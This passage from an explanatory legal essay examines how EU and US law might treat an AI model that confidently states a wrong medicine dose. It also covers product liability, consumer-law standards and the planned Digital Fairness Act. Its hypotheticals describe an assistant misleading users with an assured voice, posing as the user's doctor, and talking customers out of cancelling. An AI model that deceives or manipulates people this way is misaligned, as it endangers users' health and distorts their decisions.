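The regulator would still have to connect the injury to the way the answer was spoken. The user might have taken 500 milligrams even if the voice had sounded hesitant, because that was the number it gave. The user could base a negligence claim on the wrong number alone, without proving that the voice made any difference, so winning the claim wouldn't establish that the voice was deceptive.

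People harmed by an assistant's wrong advice may also have a claim under EU law on defective products. A revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. But in 2021, under the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a printed newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it contained a harmful health tip. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. Courts may have to decide whether a wrong dose from an assistant is a defect in the software or only bad advice, as in the newspaper case.

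Other rules would apply if the facts changed slightly. If the assistant said "As your doctor, I recommend 500 milligrams", that would probably violate AB 489. If the maker advertised doses "as reliable as your pharmacist's" without evidence, the FTC could take action against the maker, much as it did against DoNotPay. Neither change would make the dose more dangerous or necessarily make the voice more convincing.

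### Why the law covers less than the design definition

Under Shi and colleagues' definition, the assured voice could be a deceptive pattern simply because it leads people to believe a wrong dose, but consumer law usually requires a connection with trade. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, its main law against misleading sales methods, protects people's "transactional decisions", such as whether to buy something. The EU's Court of Justice interprets this term broadly enough to include the decision to enter a shop. But someone who takes too much of a drug they already own isn't making a transaction. If the same voice recommended a brand of painkiller, the directive would be much easier to apply, even though the harm might be smaller.

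The directive also covers presentation. The European Commission points out that even accurate information can mislead if the way a company presents it distorts people's decisions. A regulator could therefore object to the manner of an answer as well as its content, if it affected a transaction.

Consumer law also judges a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. This is a legal standard rather than a statistical average, so the court must decide how a typical person would react. It can use behavioural research to do so, but it doesn't have to find a practice misleading just because a particular percentage of people in a study relied on the word "definitely". A 2024 ruling accepted that the average consumer may have cognitive biases, which makes behavioural research more useful.

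The law also has a gap for small losses spread over many people. If confident wrong answers waste ten minutes for each of six million people, they lose a million hours in total. A design researcher could count this as collective harm. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, the number of people affected can help show that harm is significant. But the European Commission says the effect on each individual must also be material and significant, which losing ten minutes wouldn't be.

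There are good reasons for some of this narrowness. A fine of 7 per cent of turnover calls for a clear offence, and a law against every design that changes beliefs would cover advertising, teaching and most conversation. But these reasons apply less to milder rules. For example, a law could require companies to publish how often their assistants' confidently worded answers are wrong, without banning the wording.

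The EU's planned Digital Fairness Act is the most obvious opportunity to extend the rules. Existing consumer directives contain general bans on misleading people, which can apply to a screen or a voice, so the law firm AKD goes too far when it writes in *The Digital Fairness Act* that these directives don't address deceptive interface design. But EU governments also see gaps, and in the Council of the European Union's *Conclusions on the 2030 Consumer Agenda* (2026) they called for stronger protection against deceptive interfaces and addictive design.

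Michael McGrath, the European commissioner responsible for consumer protection, has said he will propose the Act before the end of 2026 and that it will deal with dark patterns, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026* (2026). The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on it, and Goodwin said in 2025 that it could take effect by late 2027.

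Chatbots have had only a small part in the plans for the EU's Digital Fairness Act so far. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists their use in customer service among the problems with digital contracts, alongside subscriptions that are hard to cancel. If the Act protects only decisions about buying, subscribing and cancelling, it will not cover an assistant that confidently states the wrong dose of a medicine, though it will cover one that talks a customer out of cancelling.
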